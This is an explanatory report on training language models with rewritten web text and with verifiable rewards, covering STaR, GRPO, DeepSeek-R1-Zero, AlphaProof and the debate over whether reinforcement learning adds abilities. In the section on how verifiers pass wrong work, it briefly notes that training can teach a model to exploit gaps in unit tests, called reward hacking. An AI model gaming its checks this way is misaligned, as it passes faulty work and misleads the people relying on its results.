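Kang and colleagues also put the best share of rewrites at around 30%, but the agreement with the 32% forecast is partly a coincidence, because they rewrote unfiltered web pages and didn't count the compute used for rewriting. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with the DataComp-LM dataset, which gave lower errors before any rewrites were added, the best share fell to about 8%, even without counting that compute. The gain from rewriting fell from 0.083 bits per byte to 0.006. Rewriting apparently helps less when the human text is already good.

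DatologyAI's results seem to point the other way. In its experiments, rewriting high-quality pages led to a score of 49.2%, and rewriting low-quality pages led to 48.6%. But the human half of the training text was the same high-quality text each time, and only the source of the rewrites changed. Rewriting good documents may give the best results, even if rewriting brings a larger gain to a developer who starts with poor ones.

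The best training data depends on the test. In the experiments with plentiful human text, the best share of rewritten text at 10²² operations was 32% for predicting the 16 text sources, about 75% for multiple-choice questions and 100% for mathematics and code. A model trained only on FAQ rewrites predicted text less well than one trained on the other three styles. But DatologyAI, which scores models on questions, reports that question-and-answer was the best format in an earlier rewriting method.

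The findings also differ on whether the gains last. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) introduces SynthLLM, a method that turns web documents into synthetic training data, and applies it to mathematical reasoning. According to a summary by Roberts and colleagues, the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that point. DatologyAI trained a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, 40% of them synthetic, and its lead over training on plain web text was still growing when training ended.

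DatologyAI attributes the difference between methods to variety. Rewriting everything as questions and answers helped early and then stopped helping, while BeyondWeb, DatologyAI's method, uses many formats. This explanation is plausible, and SynthLLM's plateau may likewise reflect its single subject. But DatologyAI was testing a product it sells. In its main comparison, BeyondWeb also rewrote a selected part of the DataComp-LM dataset, while the question-and-answer method rewrote the lightly filtered RedPajama dataset, so some of BeyondWeb's lead may come from better source documents.

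Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of rewrites less well than smaller ones. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis projected that paraphrases would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters. The results for the 21.9-billion-parameter model seem to contradict that projection but don't test it directly, because that model had as much fresh human text as it could use, whereas the projection concerns paraphrases that stretch a fixed body of text. The projection also extrapolates from much smaller models. Nobody has published a test of paraphrasing at that size when human text is scarce.

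There is more agreement that a better rewriter adds little. Rewriting mostly requires reading comprehension, which small models have. DatologyAI's scores rose from 47.3% to 48.8% when the rewriter grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, and only to 49.2% at 8 billion. Of four rewriters from different developers, the one with the lowest test scores produced the most useful text. Kotha and colleagues found no benefit from training a rewriter on the documents before it rewrote them. Roberts and colleagues found that a larger rewriter mattered when all the training text was rewritten, but hardly at all when only 13% was.

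### Passing the rewriter and passing the authors

Most of the evidence that a model can surpass its rewriter comes from measuring how well it predicts text, which limits what the evidence can show. Like the pretraining penalty it is based on, bits per byte gives a model a better score for matching human text, including its mistakes. When a model predicts Wikipedia better than its rewriter does, it has come closer to the human-text distribution, which is the ceiling in the original argument.

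Better prediction also barely improved the models' answers. Rewrites reduced the average prediction error on the 16 text sources by 7%, but the share of questions answered correctly rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, the model trained only on human text scored 44.9% and the one trained on half rewrites scored 44.4%. Neither test compares the models with the people who wrote the source documents, who presumably knew their own subjects much better than the models did.

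Like a model trained on the originals, a model trained on rewrites could outperform individual authors by combining what many of them knew. But a faithful rewrite adds no facts to the document, and the rewriter may introduce false claims. In one example from Roberts and colleagues, a rewriter turned a page about a geometry toy into an arithmetic problem with a worked solution that gave 62 × 5 as 252 instead of 310. A simple program could have caught the mistake before training.

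## How training on checked answers works

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. For example, a program can reject 62 × 5 = 252 without being able to write a worked problem. Developers use this to train a model on its own attempts. The model tries each problem many times, a verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely.

### Why a checker helps

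In the game 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. For 3, 3, 8 and 8, there are 1,920 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and hardly any of them work. But checking that 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) equals 24 takes only three operations.

Suppose a model solves a puzzle in one attempt out of 20. In 100 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and a checker can pick out the successes. These form a training set that is entirely correct, even though the model is wrong 95% of the time. After training on that set, the model should solve this puzzle more often, and perhaps others like it. The checker adds information about which answers are correct, which the model would not get from training on its own unchecked answers.

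In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on the game. The model solved about 4% of puzzles before training on checked attempts and 48% of new puzzles afterwards.

### From STaR to RLVR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version of the loop in *STaR*. They started with 9,741 multiple-choice common-sense questions that had answers but no reasoning. They showed ten worked examples to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and had it write its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original GPT-J on it, and used the new model to write the next batch of reasoning. They repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

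Accuracy on other questions rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Training GPT-J on the correct answers without reasoning gave 60.0%. A question that the model never answered correctly added nothing to the training set, so the loop eventually stopped producing new correct answers. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues told the model the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger but well below the 89% scored by people.

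The model also has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. GPT-2 was too weak to begin learning this way, even on addition. Some correct answers are worthless for training because they are lucky guesses, and a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning only restated the question. Sampling at a higher temperature produced more of these lucky answers and made the trained models worse.

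STaR approximates an older technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. If an attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's average reward J rises fastest in the direction

∇J = E[reward × ∇ log p(attempt)],

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model gives to the attempt, and ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Each correct attempt pulls the parameters towards making it more probable. A wrong attempt is multiplied by zero, which is the same as throwing it away.

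Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, follows this direction more closely. It updates the current model after every small batch of attempts instead of retraining the original model each round. The usual methods also make failed attempts less probable.

### One update, worked through

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a widely adopted form of RLVR called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the verifier gives attempt *i* a reward rᵢ. The advantage of that attempt is

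Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

which is the distance of its reward from the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the two successes more probable and those in the six failures less probable. The reward does not show which step made an attempt succeed, so a false start in a correct solution gets the same credit as the key idea. Over many problems, though, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures.

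If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If none or all of the eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

The full update maximises the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With an ε of 0.2, a success stops affecting the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a failure stops affecting it once it has become 20% less probable. This limits how much one lucky group of attempts can change the model. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that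 distance. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which avoids the computation needed to train a second model.

Problem difficulty matters a great deal because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. At 0.1%, fewer than 2% do. If it solves a problem 99% of the time, only 15% of groups contain a failure. As the model improves, problems eventually stop being useful, so the developer needs a supply of harder ones.

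Agashe and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems that were too hard for it. The model had to program in Q, a language for financial databases that is rare in public code, and at first it solved none of the test problems. After GRPO training, 89% of its programs were valid Q, but only 5.0% passed all five unit tests, even though the reward included partial credit for each test passed. Agashe and colleagues then put two worked examples before half the training prompts and phased them out as training went on. The resulting model solved 26.3% of the problems with no examples in the prompt.

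*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes other remedies. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the βD penalty and adds dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose attempts all get the same score with mixed ones. In the paper's own method, a model already trained with RLVR helps with one attempt in 16. When the new model picks a token that the earlier model rates as a poor choice, the earlier model picks the token instead.

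### How verifiers pass wrong work

The simplest verifier for mathematics compares a final answer with a reference answer. It ignores the reasoning, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer earns the full reward. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone must also supply the reference answer, and if it is wrong, training rewards the error. Answer matching cannot grade proofs, and Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

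A faulty program can pass its unit tests if they miss the inputs on which it fails. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has a 59% chance of passing five random tests and about a 0.5% chance of passing fifty. Training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

Good tests are hard to find. For one part of R1's training, Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which do not publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The researchers then filtered these tests using submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. They discarded tests that correct submissions failed and selected those that exposed faults in incorrect ones.

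Lean is a much stricter verifier. It is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people state theorems and prove them in steps small enough for a computer to check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules, so no person has to check the finished proof. However, the theorem itself may be stated incorrectly. For instance, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0 unless the author declares the numbers as integers. A careless translation of a problem about differences might be much easier to prove than the original, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it even though the original problem remained unproved.

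### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published R1-Zero in January 2025. Developers usually train a base model on written solutions before reinforcement learning, but Guo's team skipped this step because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could find. They gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer in marked places. Each attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for following the format.

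Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 afterwards. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, so the estimate of trillions that Epoch AI cites for R1 looks too high.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average for human contestants. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, but that is far too little to explain a gain of 62 points. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, and the same kind of vote helped the chess models. On Codeforces problems, R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human participants.

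The attempts also grew longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had given it examples of these behaviors during reinforcement learning. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers raised the length limit, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer attempts.

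R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, the version intended for general use, human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model used their versions as a guide to produce thousands more. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and outperformed 96% of Codeforces participants. The claim that a model can learn to reason well without human-written examples at this stage rests on R1-Zero's results, not R1's.

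### AlphaProof

R1-Zero could train only on problems with known answers or tests. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, can train on statements that nobody has proved, including false ones. It combines a network of 3 billion parameters with a search like AlphaZero's (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network receives what remains to be proved, suggests next steps, and estimates how far the proof is from complete. The search tries the promising steps, and Lean carries them out or rejects them.

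The system loses one point for each step, so it scores highest by finding short proofs. When a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts toward the score, which encourages the system to divide the work evenly.

The main difficulty was finding enough problems. People have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so the researchers trained a Gemini model to translate problems into Lean. It produced some 80 million formal statements from about a million problems. Many of the translations could be poor without spoiling the training, because a mistranslated statement is still either provable or not. AlphaProof randomly attempted either a proof or a disproof of each statement and learned from every attempt that Lean accepted.

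This stage used the equivalent of about 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, running for 20 days. The share of undecided statements fell steadily, and the network got better at guiding the search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulated steps per problem. Earlier versions solved a smaller share, even with far more search.

### Practice problems that machines write

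Programs canSupply problems in place of people. Agashe and colleagues used puzzles from short programs that can generate as many as a researcher wants, each with a way to check the answer. Part of R1's training set was similar, and included ciphers, logic puzzles and exercises derived from contest programs with known inputs and outputs. Such problems are easy to generate and mark, but each program produces only one kind.

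When AlphaProof's search fails to solve a problem, a language model writes many variants of it, such as simpler cases or generalisations. AlphaProof then trains on the variants with the same loop as before, using Lean to check the proofs. It learns techniques that suit the original problem without anyone having solved that problem or its variants.

The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved. The IMO set leaves out geometry, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates. One chip-day is one TPU running for a day.

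| System and computation per problem | School contests | Past IMO problems | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 chip-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 chip-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| With variants, 50 chip-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| With variants, 500 chip-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues credit training on variants with a gain of about 15 percentage points on the two harder sets, but it used 500 chip-days of computation, a thousand times the 12 chip-hours used for search alone. Extending search from two minutes to 12 hours had added 10 to 12 points. If search had kept improving at the same rate for every tenfold increase in computation, it would have reached about 56% on the IMO problems and 53% on the Putnam with the larger budget, though it might well have levelled off first. It is therefore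 unclear from these figures how much of the gain came from practising on variants and how much from the extra computation.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. It trained on variants of each problem for two to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Together, the systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI performance at silver-medal level.

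Hubert and colleagues also mention two related methods. One has a model practise on progressively simpler versions of an integral and checks its answers numerically. The other uses problems without known answers and rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. This second method has no outside check, so it also reinforces mistakes the model makes often.

### What people still supply

R1-Zero had no human solutions to copy during reinforcement learning, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on many. That model has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Some of the pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those. Guo and colleagues think this pretraining enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement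 learning to select from. Researchers disagree about whether the selection adds new abilities.

AlphaProof depended on human proofs more directly. After pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, its network learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. It began to learn from its own attempts only after that.

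People also supplied most of the problems. Guo and colleagues list 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, mostly from exams, contests and the web. These total 88,000, but the published step count and the reported 1.6 passes over the data imply about 208,000 problems for R1-Zero. The list may be incomplete or describe only the later training of R1. People also had to supply the correct answers to the mathematics and science questions. AlphaProof needed no answers or solutions, but its 80 million statements came from about a million problems in ordinary language, and the variants were based on a target that a person had chosen.

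People made the checkers too. They wrote the rules for comparing answers, built Lean, and proved the Mathlib theorems that AlphaProof can cite. The DeepMind team added about 100 elementary theorems missing from the library. Experts translated the IMO problems into Lean by hand because a faulty translation, though harmless in training, would have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem. Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, another Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest.

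People chose the goal in both systems. They rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in a set format, and AlphaProof for short proofs. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research also requires inventing new concepts and judging which questions are interesting. They regard judging which questions are interesting as an open problem. AlphaProof's reward depends only on proof length, so it gets the same reward for proving a trivial theorem as for proving an important one if the proofs are equally long.

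## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose by 62 points, but single-attempt accuracy doesn't show where an improvement came from. A base model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will usually seem unable to solve it on a single attempt. If training raises that rate to 90%, the model may have learned something new, or it may now usually write a solution that it used to write occasionally. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the ceiling argument still applies indirectly, because training is selecting among solutions the base model could already write.

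### Giving the base model more attempts

Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by letting the base model try each problem many times. The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, it has only a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts and would need about 700,000 for an even chance. Whether "the base model could already do it" therefore depends on *k*, the number of attempts allowed.

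Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model scores higher. With 128 attempts it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model scores at most 50%.

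### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing on many tests. For mathematics, they mainly compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The six mathematics tests ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

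The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, also fell behind their base models, although one had started nearly 30% ahead.

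A large *k* also makes a correct guess more likely. With only 1,000 possible answers on the AIME, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such grade-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. On the AIME, at least one attempt had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. Six problems is a small sample, but the curves also crossed on programming tests, which a model is very unlikely to pass by guessing.

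The researchers then checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. To the base model, those solutions were about as predictable as its own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence, since it comes from only two problems. The test also did not measure the total probability of all the correct solutions, which matters because any particular long solution is extremely improbable even if each of its tokens is likely.

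As reinforcement learning continued, one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. The fall was partly because its answers became less varied, but raising the temperature to restore the variety did not bring it level with the base model. Six versions of the reinforcement learning method gave similar results.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by training on reasoning that R1 had written, beat its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as currently practised does not. The result shows that the small model had room to learn. But R1 was made by applying RLVR to a much larger base model, so the new ways of reasoning could have come from that base model or from the RLVR.

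Later work supports the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing ability, at least early in training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another of the paper's experiments, training at first changed mainly the format of the model's answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internals and concludes that RLVR changes what they output without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors.

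### Reasons to doubt a general limit

Yue and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the training was often short. One of their programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The researchers leave open whether much more training could give a model abilities that its base model lacks.

Even among models of this size, the curves don't always cross. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which supplied most of the trained models for the mathematics comparison, also trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. On two sets of contest problems, that model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model for every *k* up to 128.

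Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RLVR to a trillion-parameter base model. The range of problems the model could solve grew at first, and then a longer phase of training made it more reliable within that range. They describe the early growth as unlocking "dormant pathways", which implies that it built on something already in the base model.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while its pass@k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but could no longer solve others that the base model could. As training went on, the losses increasingly cancelled the gains, so anyone looking only at the total would have concluded that the model had learned nothing new.

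The order of training may matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a model taken from pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1. The researchers hypothesize that a model already trained on the solutions refines them and is less likely to find others.

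### Starting from no successes

The clearest evidence for new abilities would come from tasks that a base model never gets right. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such tasks from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

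Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't help, because the training algorithm, GRPO, provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. So the researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. This partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when the model still produced hardly any complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising quickly to nearly 100%. Machine learning researchers call a sudden improvement after a long plateau grokking.

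The starting score of zero does not prove that the model was unable to find a solution, because 12,800 failures in a row are compatible with an average success rate of about one in 4,000. Each training step used 768 attempts, so the model made about 350,000 attempts during the plateau alone. Training can therefore pick up successes that are far too rare for a pass@128 test to detect. However, training without partial credit did not find them, so the first stage seems to have changed the model enough for later training to find them.

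Even with partial credit, the model's success rate on a harder family of puzzles stayed at zero. The researchers also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, but puzzles about comparing numbers, which were about as difficult, did not.

Earlier evidence came from ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning. According to Sun, Cao and colleagues, it expanded what a model could do on tasks where the base model did poorly, namely puzzles with letters laid out in two dimensions. They add that such results often come from large, mixed sets of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. Short experiments can also stop too soon. In one run in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy seemed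 to have levelled off at 30.0%, but another 2,000 steps raised it to 40.8%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary mathematics problems, repeating a three-step cycle three times. They first sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They then trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems. Finally, they applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty.

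This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models on two years of the AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely between models. On MATH500, it raised pass@256 by 4.7 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 18.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. A crossing found in one model may therefore be weak evidence about another.

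Across the five models, the base versions left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts each, and the trained versions solved 226 of them. The base models would probably have solved some of these with another 256 attempts, since a problem with a 0.3% success rate has about an even chance of going unsolved in that many. Chance could also make the trained versions miss problems that the base versions solved, but the totals imply that only about 38 problems went from solved to unsolved. The exact counts need some caution, because for one model the published pass rates imply 53 unsolved problems, while the count gives 86.

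Reinforcement learning's share of this gain is less clear. The method is partly distillation because it uses the stronger model's solutions, and Yue and colleagues found that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues don't report results from using those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some of the starting scores are also strangely low. One model already trained on R1's reasoning solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at pass@1, although R1 solves most of them. The test conditions may have lowered the base models' scores, in which case part of the gain reflects abilities they already had.

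### Small improvements that multiply

A model can gain an ability without learning any new step. If a solution has *M* independent steps and the model gets them right with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_*M*, its chance of getting the whole solution right is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*M*.

Tripling the reliability of each step from 30% to 90% raises the chance of completing all five steps of a solution from 0.2% to 59%. The relative increase is larger for longer solutions.

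| Reliability of each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.24% | 0.0006% |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this arithmetic to reconcile the two views in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. Reinforcement learning strengthens steps that the model can already do, which lets it complete a solution that it could almost never complete before. They count this as a new ability because they consider a model to lack an ability if it fails on all of a large number of attempts.

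In their five-step example, a base model that gets each step right 30% of the time has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and a 92% chance within 1,024. Researchers who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the model can solve it. With ten steps, the same model's chance within 1,024 attempts is only 0.6%, but a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem on its first try more than a third of the time.

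To test the idea, Wang and colleagues invented four systems of symbols with rules for combining them. In one, the model adds the positions of letters in the alphabet, counting from zero and starting again after Z, so that "A, C, Z" combined with "B, B, C" gives "B, D, B". They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

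Of the problems a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable, which here meant succeeding in at least one attempt in eight, too often to be luck. The average success rate on these problems was 60%. Accuracy on whole problems also closely followed the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, as the theory predicts. But the Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously done well, probably because the training rewards the average result and doesn't ensure that each skill is preserved.

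This explanation fits long calculations, where the difficulty is avoiding mistakes, but it doesn't account for a solution that contains a step the model never takes.

### Problems that need a different method

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on one method would switch to another when the problem required it. In one pair of problems, the training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which can be done by going through the cases. The test problem is to count the words of length *n* that can be formed from three letters when each letter is available *n* − 1 times. Here it is much easier to count every possible word and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3^*n* − 3.

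The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each setting. The model usually became much better at problems like those it had practised. Its accuracy on problems that called for a different method stayed near zero in most settings, often at exactly 0%. In the one setting where it clearly improved on such problems, by 10 points, it still used the old method and solved only the simple cases where that method was enough. On matrix-rank problems that called for a different method, training lowered accuracy from 70% to 40%.

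The model also gained little on problems that combined two skills it had practised separately. For example, it learned to find common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, but did not improve on problems that needed both. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues, whose problems only require one operation after another. Sun, Cao and colleagues likewise found that skills combined well in programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on each skill separately, their model solved 60% to 70% of problems that mixed two of them, such as a moving box with gravity. They suggest that this is because joining two pieces of code often takes no new idea. Their model, too, solved almost none of the qualitatively different cases, such as a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

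OMEGA shows a serious limit on how far reinforcement learning generalizes, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't find a new method. Every training problem could be solved with the familiar method, so training strengthened that method and never rewarded the model for finding a new one. A fairer test of discovery would train the model on problems where the familiar method fails and give it partial credit for progress. Both experiments also used small models, and larger ones may start with more methods.

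### What would settle the dispute

Those who think RLVR only brings out existing abilities would have to choose *k*, the number of attempts per problem, before the experiment. Otherwise they could answer every counterexample by giving the base model more attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, so they stop at about a thousand. Proponents of this view would also have to show that base models still catch up when the models are large and the training is long, and that the base models' correct answers come from valid reasoning.

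Showing that RLVR adds abilities requires better evidence that the base model could not solve the problems before training. A few hundred failed attempts are not enough when training uses hundreds of thousands. The trained model would have to succeed on new problems without solutions from a stronger model. Researchers would also have to sample the base model again to see how many "new" successes come from luck. The Manufactoria experiment comes closest to meeting these requirements, but it covers only one narrow kind of puzzle.

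If a solution is too rare to find by sampling, it hardly matters in practice whether the base model could have written it. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million attempts to one in two turns a useless model into a useful one for that problem. The ceiling argument is also weakened by the fact that a base model gives some probability to almost any text, so selecting among the things it could write is not much of a restriction. The practical limit is what training can find, and that limit can move because once training has made a rare step common, the model can reach solutions that build on it.

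The distinction matters more for solutions that a model can find but rarely does. Someone with a verifier can use a model that is right 1% of the time by sampling a few hundred attempts and keeping one that passes. Without a verifier, they can't pick out the correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can make a model less useful for search, even as its pass@1 improves, if it removes the occasional successes that search depends on. A developer who can check hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model on some problems, but a user who needs the first answer to be right will almost always want the trained one.

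## Results in mathematics and code that people had not written

If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, it had no human solution to imitate, and it matters much less what its base model might have written in a million attempts. The result must be correct, absent from earlier literature, and the model's own work rather than that of the people guiding it. Claims of this kind have failed on each of these points.

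### Checking correctness, novelty and credit

The best check of correctness in mathematics is a proof in Lean, but an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will continue with only a warning. Quartz (2026) reported that there were no such gaps in the files for ten proofs by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in August 2026. Someone also has to check that the file states the right theorem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. If a proof has no Lean version, experts have to read it.

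A correct proof from a model may already be in print. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which was useful, but people had written the proofs in them.

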